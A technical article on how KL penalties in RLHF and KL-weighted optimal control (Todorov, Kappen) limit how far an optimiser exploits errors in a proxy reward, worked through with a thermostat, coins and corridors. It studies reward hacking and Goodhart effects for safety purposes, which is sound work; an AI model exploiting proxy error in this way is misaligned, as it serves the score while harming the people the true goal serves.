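# KL penalties and control-effort costs as limits on the exploitation of proxy error

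## Proxy error, reference behaviour and the cost of departing from it

A Kullback–Leibler (KL) penalty is a term that designers add to an optimisation problem to keep its solution close to a known behaviour. In optimal control, the mathematics of finding the best way to steer a system, the known behaviour is what the system does when nobody steers it, and the penalty represents the effort of steering. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains language models on people's judgements of their answers, the known behaviour is that of the model before this training. The penalty has a further use in both fields because the score being optimised is usually an imperfect proxy for what the designers want, and staying close to the known behaviour may leave fewer ways to exploit the difference.

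A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each available action in each situation. A reward is a number attached to an outcome, higher for better outcomes. The true reward, V, is the quantity the designers care about. Often nobody can measure it directly, so they optimise a proxy reward, U, instead. The proxy error, e = U − V, is positive wherever the proxy overrates an outcome. The subtraction makes sense only if U and V share a scale because, as Wahi (2026) points out in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, changing the proxy's units or zero point also changes e.

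A thermostat illustrates all of this. The designers want the air around the people in a room to be at 20°C, but the controller has only a sensor on the wall. The U.S. Department of Energy advises householders to mount thermostats on an interior wall, away from sunlight, draughts and windows, to prevent "ghost readings" and keep the furnace from running needlessly. In this example, a movable warm-air vent can blow directly onto the sensor. The vent has three positions, and each reward is the negative of the temperature's distance from 20°C.

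| Vent points at | Share of time, uncontrolled | Sensor | People | U | V | e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the middle of the room | 0.6 | 19°C | 19°C | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| the window | 0.3 | 17°C | 17°C | −3 | −3 | 0 |
| the sensor | 0.1 | 20°C | 16°C | 0 | −4 | 4 |

The second column describes a vent that drifts between positions on its own. This behaviour is the reference policy, π0, and departures from it will be penalised. Its expected proxy reward is −1.5, its expected true reward is −1.9 and its expected proxy error is 0.4. A controller that maximises U points the vent at the sensor and leaves it there, which raises the proxy reward to 0, lowers the true reward to −4 and increases the proxy error to 4.

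The exploited error is the rise in expected proxy error from the reference policy to the optimised policy, here 4 − 0.4 = 3.6. It equals the gap between the proxy's gain of 1.5 and the true change of −2.1. Wahi proposes using the same difference to separate the initial miscalibration from the miscalibration that optimisation added.

Under the reference policy, U and V have a correlation of about +0.39, so an engineer who logged both temperatures while the vent drifted would have found nothing alarming. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that a positive correlation in a reference distribution does not establish that the policy with the highest proxy value also has the highest target value. The paper also warns against assuming that all proxies become harmful under optimization pressure. If the vent could not reach the third position, the same sensor would lead the controller to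 the best available setting.

### Why optimisation selects for error

The controller needed no information about the fault to exploit it, because it kept whatever scored highest. Choosing the highest score favours overestimated options even when the errors are noise that averages to zero for every option. Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse, after a 2006 paper by James Smith and Robert Winkler. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) reproduces their figures for options that are all truly worth zero, each estimated with independent normal noise of standard deviation one. The highest estimate exceeds the true value by an average of 0.56 with two options, 0.85 with three, 1.03 with four and 1.54 with ten. The average error grows with the number of options, though each additional option adds less than the one before.

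The proof takes one line. Let a\* be the option with the highest proxy value and a′ the option with the highest true value. Then

e(a\*) = U(a\*) − V(a\*) ≥ U(a\*) − V(a′) ≥ U(a′) − V(a′) = e(a′).

The first inequality holds because no option has a higher true value than a′, and the second holds because no option has a higher proxy value than a\*. The noise does not affect which option is a′, so the error at a′ averages zero. The error of the chosen option must therefore average zero or more.

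Expected disappointment is greatest when the options have equal true values, because then only noise separates their estimates. Differences in true value reduce it, but less than Smith and Winkler first thought. Their 2006 paper put it at 0.22 for three options whose true values lie one standard deviation apart. Their *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007) attributes that number to a faulty simulation and replaces it with 0.54. At a spacing of three standard deviations, the best option has the highest estimate 98% of the time, but the expected disappointment is still 0.07.

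An error common to every option does no damage of this kind. If the sensor read two degrees high wherever the vent pointed, and the reward were simply the temperature reading, the ranking of the positions would stay as it was. What optimisation can exploit is variation in the error, and its size relative to the variation in true reward sets the rate. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) works this out for a proxy that equals the true reward plus independent noise. In the notation used here, and up to a remainder term,

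E[V | U = u] ≈ E[V] + (u − E[U]) × Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(e)).

If the error varies as much as the true reward, half of every additional point on the proxy is error. In this model, the true reward rises more slowly than the proxy but cannot fall as the proxy rises. Yet the same paper records cases in which it did, so either the error violated the model's assumptions or some other mechanism caused the fall.

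*Embedded Agency* (2019) lists four mechanisms under Goodhart's law, the maxim that a measure ceases to be a good one once it becomes a target. One is the optimizer's curse. Another, extremal Goodhart, occurs when a proxy is sound for typical outcomes but fails for the atypical ones that strong optimisation tends to reach. The thermostat is closer to extremal Goodhart because, when the vent drifts freely, its error is confined to a tenth of the time.

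This gives designers a reason to care about the reference policy. If the large errors lie in behaviour that the reference rarely produces, a penalty on departures from the reference discourages that behaviour. To work out how much error the policy can still exploit under such a penalty, we need a unit for measuring departure.

### Measuring departure with a coin

Let the reference be a fair coin, and let a policy consist of nothing but the choice of a bias. Todorov (2009), in *Efficient computation of optimal actions*, uses this same toy, with the fair coin standing for a system that nobody is controlling. To measure how far a biased coin departs from the fair one, take the logarithm of the ratio between the new probability and the old for each outcome, and average those logarithms using the new probabilities:

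KL(π‖π0) = Σ π(a) ln[π(a) / π0(a)].

For a coin that lands heads three times in four, compared with a fair coin, the log ratio is ln(0.75/0.5) = 0.405 for heads and ln(0.25/0.5) = −0.693 for tails. The average is 0.75 × 0.405 − 0.25 × 0.693, or about 0.131. The average is zero when the two coins are identical and positive otherwise.

| Probability of heads | KL(biased‖fair) | KL(fair‖biased) |
|---|---|---|
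| 0.6 | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| 0.75 | 0.131 | 0.144 |
| 0.9 | 0.368 | 0.511 |
| 1 | 0.693 | infinite |

These figures are in nats, the unit for natural logarithms. Logarithms to base two would give bits, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. If the coin is biased, each toss gives on average KL(biased‖fair) nats of evidence for "biased" over "fair", measured as the difference in their log-likelihoods. For the 0.6 coin that is only about 0.02 nats per toss, but the divergence adds up over independent tosses, so a hundred give about 2 nats. Near the reference, the divergence grows with the square of the departure. Moving the probability of heads from 0.6 to 0.7 doubles the bias and roughly quadruples the divergence, from 0.020 to 0.082.

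The two columns of the table differ because they average over different probabilities, and the last row shows how large the difference can be. A policy that always produces heads has a divergence of ln 2 = 0.693 nats from a fair-coin reference. If instead the reference always lands heads and the policy sometimes lands tails, the ratio for tails has a zero in the denominator and the divergence is infinite. A policy can therefore drop some of the reference's actions and keep a finite divergence, but giving any probability to an action the reference never takes makes the divergence infinite.

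Todorov builds this into the model by forbidding the controller any transition that never occurs under the passive dynamics, the system's motion without control. The rule keeps the divergence well defined and excludes physically impossible jumps. *Linear reinforcement learning in planning, grid fields, and cognitive control* imposes the same requirement on its decision-maker. The infinite case seldom arises with language models. As Wahi notes, a standard model gives some positive probability to every allowed finite text, so the penalty for each text is finite, however unlikely the text was at the start.

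If a policy always takes one action, its divergence from the reference is ln(1/p), where p is the reference probability of that action. The divergence therefore grows slowly as the action becomes rarer under the reference. For the thermostat's third position, with p = 0.1, it is 2.30 nats. It is 6.9 nats when p is one in a thousand and 13.8 nats when p is one in a million.

KL divergence also ignores the direction in which a policy departs from the reference. Wahi gives an example with three outputs that the reference produces equally often. All have a true reward of zero, but the proxy wrongly assigns 1 to the second. A policy with probabilities 0.7, 0.15 and 0.15 has a divergence of 0.280 nats from the reference and less proxy error. Another, with probabilities 1/3, 0.4 and 4/15, has a divergence of only 0.013 nats and more proxy error than the reference. A limit on divergence therefore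 at best limits how much error a policy could exploit, and the amount it does exploit depends on which outputs the proxy scores wrongly.

For a policy that acts many times, *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) averages the divergence between the new and reference policies' action probabilities in each state over the states that the new policy reaches. Todorov's supplementary notes describe the divergence at each step as a natural measure of how "large" an action is, meaning how far it pushes the system from its default behaviour.

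### A price per nat, or a cap on nats

Designers can charge for departure in two ways. A penalty sets a price: each nat of divergence costs β units of reward, and the policy may depart as far as the proxy reward justifies. A budget sets a cap: the divergence may not exceed K nats, and below the cap it costs nothing. The objective used from here on is the penalised one,

maximise E[U] − β KL(π‖π0),

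with both terms taken under the policy π. At β = 0 only the proxy counts. As β grows without limit, the best policy approaches the reference. The exact solution between these extremes comes from control theory, but three candidate policies already show what the charge does to the thermostat.

With β = 1, one nat of divergence lowers the total by as much as one degree of error on the sensor. Leaving the vent to drift scores −1.5, with no penalty. Pointing it permanently at the sensor earns a proxy reward of 0 but diverges by 2.30 nats, for a total of −2.30, so full exploitation no longer beats drifting. If the vent instead points at the sensor half the time and otherwise drifts between the other two positions in their original proportions, the proxy reward is −0.83 and the divergence is 0.51 nats. The total of −1.34 is better than either of the others, so some exploitation still improves the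 score. The exploited error is 1.6, compared with 3.6 without the penalty.

A cap of one nat would also forbid the permanent setting and permit the half-time one. But the cap and the penalty respond differently to a change in the scale of U. If we multiply U by ten and keep β at 1, the penalty gives the drifting vent a score of −15, while the permanent setting still scores −2.30 and becomes much the best of the three. Under a penalty, only the ratio of U to β matters. The rescaling makes no difference under the cap, because a setting that exceeds the cap is forbidden however much proxy reward it earns. Kwa and colleagues note that RLHF developers often adjust β during training to hold the divergence near a target, which makes the penalty behave much like a cap.

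The error in this room can never exceed four degrees. When a proxy's error has no such limit, it matters how often very large errors occur under the reference. An error is light-tailed if the average of exp(te) under the reference is finite for some positive t, as it is for normally distributed sensor noise. It is heavy-tailed if that average is infinite for every positive t, as it is for a fault that produces errors above x degrees with a probability that shrinks only like 1/x². A language model with a limited context length can produce only finitely many texts, so the error on them cannot be heavy-tailed by this definition. Kwa and colleagues therefore count an error as heavy-tailed in effect if it reaches large enough values and a heavy-tailed distribution describes it well over that range.

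The distinction matters even when there is no penalty for departing from the reference behaviour. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) models optimisation as keeping only the outcomes whose proxy score exceeds a threshold, then raising the threshold. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) reviews results from models of this type. In the distributions studied, further selection keeps improving the true reward when that reward has a heavier tail than the error. As the error's tail gets heavier relative to the reward's, further selection first stops helping and then lowers the true reward.

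## Control problems in which effort is measured as KL divergence

The three thermostat policies were guesses, and better ones may exist. Control theorists have exactly solved a more general version of the problem, in which actions have consequences over many steps and a reference behaviour is the default at each step. Their solution shows which policy a KL penalty selects, and therefore which of a proxy's errors that policy exploits.

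### The Bellman equation

In a stochastic control problem, a controller takes an action u when a system is in state x. The action incurs an immediate cost ℓ(x, u), and the system moves to a next state x′ with a probability that depends on x and u. Costs are negative rewards. The aim is to minimise the expected total cost until the system reaches a terminal state, such as a parking space or the exit from a maze. The controller cannot simply choose the action with the lowest immediate cost at each step, because that action may lead to a state with high future costs. Planning for every possible future is also infeasible because, as Todorov notes, the number of futures grows exponentially with time.

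The standard remedy is to summarise the future in one number per state. The cost-to-go, v(x), is the expected total cost of starting at x and acting optimally from then on. It satisfies the Bellman equation:

v(x) = min over u of { ℓ(x, u) + E[v(x′)] }.

An agent that knows v can act optimally by looking one step ahead. Finding v is hard because it appears on both sides of the equation, and on one side it is inside a minimisation over actions. The best action in each state depends on v, and v depends on the best actions in all the states that may follow. The minimum generally has no formula, so algorithms start from a guess at v, search through the actions in every state, update the guess and repeat.

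### A controller that sets the probabilities itself

Emanuel Todorov's *Linearly-solvable Markov decision problems*, a conference paper of 2006, changes what counts as an action. An instruction such as "go left" matters only through the probabilities it gives to the possible next states. Todorov therefore lets the controller choose those probabilities directly, so that an action is a whole distribution u(x′|x). Without control, the system follows its passive dynamics p(x′|x), for example a random walk on a graph. The controller may reshape these dynamics, but it pays for doing so:

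ℓ(x, u) = q(x) + KL(u(·|x) ‖ p(·|x)).

The state cost q(x) can be any function of the state. The second term is the control effort, and here each nat adds one unit of cost.

Todorov also interprets the effort term as a payment. Before each transition, the controller sets a price for every possible next state, equal to ln[u(x′|x)/p(x′|x)]. The price is positive for states it has made more likely and negative for those it has made less likely. After the transition, the controller pays the price of the state that occurred, and the KL divergence is the expected payment.

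*Action-Constrained Markov Decision Processes With Kullback–Leibler Cost* (Bušić and Meyn, 2018) credits Kárný with an earlier, similar model from 1996, though without the complete solution. Hilbert Kappen had meanwhile found a corresponding result for continuous-time systems. *Linearly Solvable Optimal Control* (Dvijotham and Todorov, 2012) describes Kappen's and Todorov's work as independent, although both started from the same change of variable, which had gone unused in practical control for more than thirty years. The survey *Probabilistic design of optimal sequential decision-making algorithms in learning and control* (2022) traces KL-control to both Kappen and Todorov.

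### From a minimum to a linear equation

With the new cost, the Bellman equation becomes

v(x) = q(x) + min over u of E_u[ ln( u(x′|x) / p(x′|x) ) + v(x′) ],

where E_u averages over next states drawn from u. Todorov solves the minimisation in four steps.

1. Define the desirability of a state as z(x) = exp(−v(x)). It is large where the cost-to-go is small. Since v = −ln z, the two terms in the brackets combine into a single logarithm, ln[u/(pz)].

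2. The average of that logarithm would be a KL divergence if the product pz were a probability distribution, but its values do not sum to one. Their sum is G[z](x) = Σ p(x′|x) z(x′), the average desirability of the next state under the passive dynamics. Dividing pz by G[z](x), and correcting for the division, turns the expression into KL(u ‖ pz/G[z]) − ln G[z](x).

3. Only the divergence now depends on u, and it falls to its minimum of zero when its two distributions are equal. The optimal control is therefore u\*(x′|x) = p(x′|x) z(x′) / G[z](x).

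4. With the divergence at zero, what remains is v(x) = q(x) − ln G[z](x). Changing the sign and exponentiating gives z(x) = exp(−q(x)) G[z](x).

The final equation no longer contains a minimisation. It is linear in z because G[z] is an average of z weighted by the passive dynamics, which the designer knows beforehand. In terminal states, z is exp(−q).

A corridor with two rooms shows the equation at work. The near room opens onto the exit, and the far room opens only onto the near one. Without control, a robot in the far room always moves to the near room. From the near room it leaves or turns back with equal probability. Each step that begins inside the corridor costs 1, and the exit costs nothing, so its desirability is 1. The equations are

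z(near) = e⁻¹ × (½ × 1 + ½ × z(far)) and z(far) = e⁻¹ × z(near).

Their solution is z(near) = 0.197 and z(far) = 0.073, which correspond to costs-to-go of 1.62 and 2.62. In the near room, the optimal controller raises the probability of leaving from 0.5 to 0.93. Without control, the expected cost from that room would be 3. If the controller forced the robot to leave at once, the cost would be 1 for the step plus ln 2 for the effort, or 1.69. The optimal cost of 1.62 is slightly lower because the controller leaves a small chance of a wrong turn.

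The same method works on much larger problems. A computer can solve the equations by starting with any positive guess for the nonterminal states and repeatedly applying the right-hand side. In Todorov's simulation of a car that must park on a hill, this procedure found control laws as good as those from two standard algorithms, and did so about ten times faster than one and a hundred times faster than the other.

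### The coin and the thermostat

Todorov's coin-toss example is the smallest case. Heads has a cost of 1, Tails has a cost of 0, and the coin is fair without control. The tosses are independent, so each can be optimized without considering later ones. The desirabilities are e⁻¹ = 0.37 for Heads and e⁰ = 1 for Tails, and the optimal probability of Heads is 0.5 × 0.37 / (0.5 × 0.37 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.27.

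| Probability of Heads | Expected state cost | KL from the fair coin | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.11 | 0.38 |
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.37 | 0.47 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

Eliminating Heads is worse than leaving the coin alone. The first reductions in Heads add almost no divergence, because the divergence is flat near the reference. When the probability of Heads is h, a further small reduction adds ln[(1 − h)/h] nats of divergence per unit of probability, while the expected state cost falls at a constant rate of one. These rates are equal at h = 0.27. As h approaches zero, the divergence added per unit of probability grows without limit, so no finite state cost makes it optimal to remove an outcome completely. If Heads had a state cost of 5 instead of 1, the optimal coin would still land on Heads about seven times in a thousand.

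The thermostat follows the same pattern, with rewards in place of costs and the price β restored. Dividing the penalised objective by β shows that U/β takes the place of −v, which gives the tilted policy:

π\*(a) = π0(a) exp(U(a)/β) / Z, where Z = Σ π0(a) exp(U(a)/β).

Only this policy achieves the maximum of the penalised objective, β ln Z. At β = 1 the vent points at the middle of the room with probability 0.66, at the window with probability 0.04 and at the sensor with probability 0.30. The objective is −1.09, compared with −1.34 for the best of the earlier guesses. The exploited error is 0.79, down from 3.6 without a penalty. But the expected true reward is −1.98, slightly below the −1.9 of a vent that drifts, so with this penalty the people in the room would still be better off without the controller.

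At β = 2 they are better off with it. The vent points at the sensor 19% of the time, and the true reward rises to −1.82. The tilt still moves the vent away from the window, which is a real improvement, but it gives less weight to the faulty reading.

If the proxy is U = V + e, where V is the true value and e is the error, then the tilt exp(U/β) is the product of exp(V/β) and exp(e/β). An outcome that the proxy overrates by e therefore has exp(e/β) times the weight that V alone would give it.

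Guan, Raginsky and Willett (2014), in *Online Markov Decision Processes with Kullback–Leibler Control Cost*, bound how far such a mistake can move the policy. If two policies are tilts of the same passive dynamics, the divergence between them is at most s²/8, where s is the range (maximum minus minimum) of the difference between the functions in their exponents. For a single decision with KL penalty coefficient β, s is the range of the proxy error divided by β. The thermostat's errors run from 0 to 4, so at β = 1 the bound is 2 nats. The actual divergence of the policy tilted by the proxy from the one tilted by the true reward is 0.85 nats. Doubling β reduces the bound to 0.5 nats.

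In problems with many steps, the exponents contain costs-to-go, in which errors in the state cost accumulate. Guan and colleagues show that the cost-to-go still changes at most in proportion to the largest error in the state cost. The constant of proportionality depends on how large the costs can be, and the proof requires passive dynamics that mix quickly enough for the influence of the starting state to fade. The guarantee is useful for small errors but becomes weak as the error grows relative to the weight on the KL penalty.

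### What the passive dynamics never do

Todorov forbids transitions that never occur under the passive dynamics. The optimal control satisfies this constraint because it multiplies passive probabilities by desirabilities, so a probability of zero stays zero.

If the vent never pointed at the sensor under the reference policy, no value of β and no sensor reading could lead the controller to point it there. This protection is absolute, unlike any other that a KL penalty provides, but it is lost if the reference policy gives that position any probability at all. Suppose the reference policy pointed the vent at the sensor one time in a million and, as before, at the middle of the room with probability 0.6. The controller would point it at the sensor more often than at the middle once the sensor position's advantage of one unit of proxy reward exceeded β ln(600,000), which happens when β falls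 below about 0.075.

The support condition applies only to single transitions, so a state it rules out in one step may still be reachable in several. In the corridor, the robot cannot go from the far room to the exit in one step, however heavily staying inside is penalized, but the controller can bring it there in two. Guan and colleagues assume that the passive dynamics can reach every state from every other in some number of steps. Under that assumption, the support condition prohibits shortcuts but makes no state unreachable. A designer who relies on it to keep a system out of a dangerous state must check every sequence of permitted steps that could lead there.

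### Whole paths instead of single steps

The same result follows, more directly, from treating a complete path through the states as one outcome. Kappen, Gómez and Opper (2009), in *Optimal control as a graphical model inference problem*, take this route. Let π0(τ) be the probability of a path τ under the passive dynamics, π(τ) its probability under control, and C(τ) the sum of the state costs along it. The probability of a path is a product of step probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum, and the expected efforts of the separate steps add up to the divergence between the two path distributions. The total expected cost is therefore

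KL(π ‖ π0) + E_π[C] = E_π[ ln( π(τ) / (π0(τ) exp(−C(τ))) ) ].

Kappen and colleagues write ψ for the function in the denominator, π0(τ) exp(−C(τ)). In their notation, where p is the controlled distribution, the entire cost of control is KL(p‖ψ). The sum of ψ over all paths is Z, which is usually less than one. Dividing by it gives a proper distribution, and the argument that solved the single step applies again. The best path distribution is

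π\*(τ) = π0(τ) exp(−C(τ)) / Z,

and its total cost is −ln Z. Under optimal control the system therefore takes the paths it might have taken anyway, with the expensive ones made rarer.

The step-by-step solution agrees with this. Each optimal step probability equals exp(−q(x)) p(x′|x) z(x′)/z(x). When these are multiplied along a path, every intermediate desirability cancels, because it appears once in a numerator and once in a denominator. The product is the passive probability of the path times the exponential of minus its cost, divided by the desirability of the starting state, which is Z.

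Z is also an average of exp(−C) over passive paths, so in principle an engineer could find the cost of optimal control without searching over controls, by running the uncontrolled system many times and averaging exp(−C) across the runs. In practice, as Dvijotham and Todorov explain, the passive system may rarely do what the optimal one does, so a few unusual runs can dominate the average. They instead sample runs from a provisional controller and reweight them to correct for the change.

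The formula has the form of Bayes' rule, with the passive dynamics as the prior and exp(−C) as the likelihood of some evidence. Kappen and colleagues use this correspondence to apply approximate methods from statistics to problems too large to solve exactly. In these terms, a proxy that understates a path's cost by e units multiplies the path's odds by exp(e), as false evidence of that strength would. In a control problem with nonnegative costs, exp(−C) never exceeds one, so Z is always finite. If the reward has no upper limit, Z may be infinite.

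When a controller plans over paths, the penalised optimum favours goals that the passive dynamics can reach in many ways, a preference that the one-step examples don't show. Todorov illustrates this with a graph in which one state has several equally short routes to the goal and another has only one good exit. In the first state, the controller can follow the random walk and incur no KL penalty. In the second, it must steer, and the expected penalty of 0.6 nats makes that state worse. A proxy error on a well-connected outcome therefore takes less control effort to exploit than an equal error at the end of a narrow route.

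### When the state cost swamps the price of effort

In the corridor, forcing the robot out of the near room takes ln 2 nats, however urgent it is to leave. Todorov proves more generally that the effort in any state cannot exceed −ln p_min, where p_min is the smallest nonzero transition probability in the passive dynamics. No controlled probability can exceed one, so the log ratio of controlled to passive probability is at most ln(1/p_min). State costs have no such upper limit, and Todorov uses this difference to find shortest paths with the framework.

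The construction takes a random walk on a graph as the passive dynamics and charges a cost ρ for every step that starts outside the destination. With no charge for effort, the cost-to-go divided by ρ would be exactly the number of steps on the shortest path. With the charge it is somewhat larger. Since the effort per step is bounded, the excess shrinks as ρ grows, and in the limit v(x)/ρ equals the length of the shortest path. The corridor has path lengths of 1 and 2:

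| Cost per step, ρ | v/ρ in the near room | v/ρ in the far room | Probability of turning back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.62 | 2.62 | 0.068 |
| 3 | 1.23 | 2.23 | 0.0012 |
| 10 | 1.07 | 2.07 | about 1 in a billion |

In the last row, the controller almost never makes a move that the reference makes half the time, and its total effort is about 0.69 nats.

Todorov tested the method on a map of the internet with 190,914 routers and 609,066 connections. At ρ = 40, every estimated path length exceeded the correct one by less than one step, so rounding down gave the exact length. The only limit on increasing ρ further was numerical, because exp(−ρ) eventually becomes too small for a computer to distinguish from zero.

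This is useful for finding routes, where the designer wants the random walk to stop mattering, but it also shows how a KL penalty can fail to limit proxy error. Multiplying every state cost by ρ has the same effect on behaviour as dividing the weight on the KL divergence by ρ. If the map marks the wrong router as the destination, a controller with a large ρ will take the shortest path to that router, and the KL penalty will barely slow it.

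The tilted policy shows when a fixed price gives way. The odds of outcome a against outcome b are

π\*(a)/π\*(b) = [π0(a)/π0(b)] × exp( (U(a) − U(b))/β ),

so a becomes the more likely of the two once its advantage on the proxy exceeds β ln[π0(b)/π0(a)]. The threshold rises only with the logarithm of a's rarity. In the thermostat, the middle of the room is six times as likely as the sensor position under the reference, and the sensor position scores one unit more, so the price gives way at β = 0.56. With the proxy multiplied by ten and β left at 1, as in the earlier comparison with a cap, the tilted policy points the vent at the sensor more than 99.9% of the time.

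A game that Kappen and colleagues simulated suggests that lowering β can change the optimal policy suddenly. Two hunters move at random on a five-by-five grid unless steered. Either can catch a hare alone for a reward of 2, while a stag is worth 10 but requires both. The parameter λ corresponds to β. At λ = 10 the optimal policy sends each hunter after a hare, because coordinating on the stag would depart too far from the random walk. At λ = 0.1 both go for the stag. In versions with up to ten hunters, the optimal cost changed sharply near λ = 1, and more sharply the larger the system, which they compare to a phase transition in physics. The evidence is only suggestive, because they studied one game and used an approximate method for the larger cases. If other problems behave the same way, a designer who lowers β in small steps could see little change for a long time and then a different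 strategy.

### Noise and control must be interchangeable

The linear equation holds only for problems that meet certain requirements. The main one, in Dvijotham and Todorov's formulation, is that the controller can produce every outcome that could happen by chance, and no others. Todorov's model meets this requirement by giving the controller power over every transition probability. Many real systems do not meet it, because some of their randomness is outside the controller's influence.

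Bušić and Meyn give the example of a car that must climb a hill to a parking space in wind and rain. The passive dynamics include the weather, so a controller that tilts them towards desirable states would make good weather more likely, which no driver can do. *Ordinary Differential Equation Methods For Markov Decision Processes* (2016) notes that the passive dynamics represent randomness from nature in most applications, so the difficulty is widespread.

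Ignoring the restriction produces overconfident plans. Suppose a lottery ticket wins one time in a million and the prize is worth 20 units of reward. The ticket's expected value is 0.00002. Applying the formula ln Σ π0 exp(U) as if the controller could choose the winning number gives 6.2, which is the prize minus the 13.8 nats of effort that choosing it would take. Bušić and Meyn prove that if the controller can reshape only its own moves, the optimal policy for those moves is still tilted, with the value of each move averaged over the random outcomes that may follow. The linear equation no longer holds, and they replace it with a differential equation that yields the optimal policies for a range of weights on the KL penalty. A laptop solved this equation in under an hour for a 1,125-state simulation of a drone flying through changing wind.

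A second restriction is that the penalty on effort depends on the amount of noise. The less random the passive dynamics are, the less probable any departure is under them, and the larger its divergence in nats. In continuous time, where the divergence reduces to a quadratic cost of effort, halving the amplitude of the noise quadruples the penalty on the same control signal. Todorov suggests compensating by raising the state costs, which amounts to changing β. A designer therefore needs to know how random the reference is, as well as the penalty per nat, to judge how strong the restraint is.

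The cost of effort must also be a KL divergence, and Kappen and colleagues note that for some control problems no choice of passive dynamics gives the costs that form. Discounting, which gives less weight to later costs, also breaks the linearity, though the optimal control is still a tilt of the passive dynamics. Todorov found that approximation can work well. For a standard problem about when to repair a deteriorating machine, with ten possible levels of repair, he constructed passive dynamics and state costs under which each level had its original cost. The resulting policy had a cost 0.9% above the optimum, compared with 64% for a random policy. He had no theoretical bound on the approximation error.

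## How an effort cost turns proxy error into a bounded offset

So far the controller has chosen between separate outcomes, such as the three positions of a vent. A motor or rudder instead applies a force of any size to something that moves continuously while noise disturbs it. Here the KL divergence becomes a familiar effort cost in engineering, the square of the control force. This setting is also simple enough to calculate exactly how far a controller will follow a proxy error, and at what penalty weight the restraint fails.

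### A force on a noisy system

Kappen (2005), in *A linear theory for control of non-linear stochastic systems*, considers a system whose position x changes over a short time dt by

dx = b(x, t) dt + u dt + dξ.

The drift b is the motion the system would have without control, u is the control force, and dξ is a random kick with mean zero and variance ν dt. The controller minimises the expected sum of a cost for the final position, a cost for the positions along the way, and an effort cost of ½Ru² per unit time. The drift and the position costs can take any form, but the force must add to the motion and its cost must be quadratic.

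In continuous time, the Bellman equation becomes a nonlinear differential equation for the cost-to-go J. Kappen makes it linear by writing J = −λ ln ψ, with λ = νR, where ψ corresponds to Todorov's desirability. As in the discrete case, the solution is an average over uncontrolled paths. Physicists call such an average a path integral, which gives path integral control its name.

A longer paper, Kappen's *Path integrals and symmetry breaking for optimal control theory* (2005), uses the solution to compute the force. The optimal push is the weighted average of the first random kick in each uncontrolled run from the present state, where each run has a weight of exp(−cost/λ). The controller therefore deliberately imitates the random kicks that began the lowest-cost runs. When a faulty sensor measures the costs, these runs include some that scored well because of the sensor's errors.

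### Squared effort as KL divergence

Take a short interval of length h, and write σ² for the noise variance ν. Without control, the next position y has a normal distribution with mean m = x + bh and variance σ²h. A force u moves the mean to m + uh and leaves the variance alone. The log ratio of the controlled density to the uncontrolled one is

[(y − m)² − (y − m − uh)²] / (2σ²h) = u(y − m)/σ² − u²h/(2σ²).

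The KL divergence is the average of this quantity under control, where y − m averages uh. The first term therefore averages u²h/σ², and subtracting the second leaves u²h/(2σ²). Adding up the intervals gives

KL(controlled paths ‖ uncontrolled paths) = E[ ∫ u²/(2σ²) dt ].

Todorov states the result for one interval, and Kappen and colleagues derive it for whole paths. The total divergence doesn't depend on the length of the interval, because halving it halves the divergence per interval and doubles the number of intervals. A force of 1 against noise with σ = 1 adds half a nat of divergence per unit of time. With a penalty of β per nat, the penalty for a force u is βu²/(2σ²) per unit of time. This is Kappen's ½Ru² with R = β/σ², so his λ equals β.

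Before averaging, the log ratio also contains a random part that depends on the noise. Stamatescu (2026), in *The response field approach to path integral control*, keeps this part in the cost and notes that the total cost under optimal control is then the same on every path. If a path scores well on the proxy, whether accurately or because of an error, its log ratio is higher by just enough to cancel the gain.

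Todorov's discrete controller could choose any distribution over next states, while a force can only shift a normal one. This restriction makes no difference in the continuous limit. Over a short enough interval, the logarithm of a smooth desirability function is almost a straight line, so multiplying a normal density by the function is almost the same as multiplying it by exp(ay), which shifts the mean by a times the variance and does not change the shape.

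A controller that halved the amplitude of the random kicks would add about 0.32 nats of divergence in every interval, however short, so its total divergence over any fixed period would grow without limit as the intervals shrank. A controller whose divergence must stay finite therefore cannot reduce the noise itself in continuous time, but it can still hold the system closer to its centre with a force that opposes each displacement.

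### Cheap directions and expensive ones

With one dimension and one force, some λ always satisfies λ = νR. With several dimensions, and each force acting on its own coordinate, Kappen's method requires the matrix of effort weights to be proportional to the inverse of the noise matrix. Pushing is therefore penalized more heavily in directions with less noise, and the controller may not push at all in a direction with no noise.

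Suppose a boat's sideways motion has a noise variance of 1 per unit of time and its forward motion a variance of 0.01. The effort cost of pushing it at unit speed is then half a nat per unit of time sideways and 50 nats forward. If the proxy overrates movement equally in both directions, and the two are otherwise alike, the controller will push a hundred times harder sideways. The effort cost therefore protects least against errors in the directions where the system already fluctuates most. This may be tolerable, since engineers have the best chance of seeing those errors in records of uncontrolled behaviour.

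A real effort cost need not match a KL penalty. Moving in any direction may use the same amount of fuel, and if the noise is uneven, a designer who penalizes fuel use is no longer penalizing KL divergence. The match also requires noise and control to act in the same places, as in Todorov's model. In Kappen's example, a force directly changes an object's velocity but not its position, so the noise must not directly disturb the position either.

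### Waiting before committing

The amount of noise can change the kind of strategy that is optimal, as well as the size of the push. Kappen shows this with a particle that travels at constant speed towards a barrier with two narrow slits, at heights +1 and −1. Either slit will do. With x for the present height and T for the time left before the barrier, the optimal vertical push is

u = [tanh(x/(νT)) − x] / T.

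Near the midline, tanh(x/(νT)) is approximately x/(νT), so the controller steers back towards the middle when νT is above 1 and outwards to the nearer slit when it is below 1. With ν = 1 and the particle at a height of 0.1, the push is −0.025 when two units of time remain and +0.19 when half a unit remains. Without noise, the controller would already apply +0.45 with two units remaining.

Waiting saves effort because the noise may still carry the particle to either slit, and an early push may have to be undone. Kappen calls the change at νT = 1 symmetry breaking, which is the physics term for a balanced state giving way to one of several equivalent alternatives.

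Noise can also change which route is best. Kappen imagines a drunken spider that can walk home over a narrow bridge or around a lake. At a noise variance of 0.001, the best route is the shortest one, which from some starting points crosses the bridge. At 0.1, the spider would almost certainly fall off the bridge, so the best route goes around the lake, well clear of the shore.

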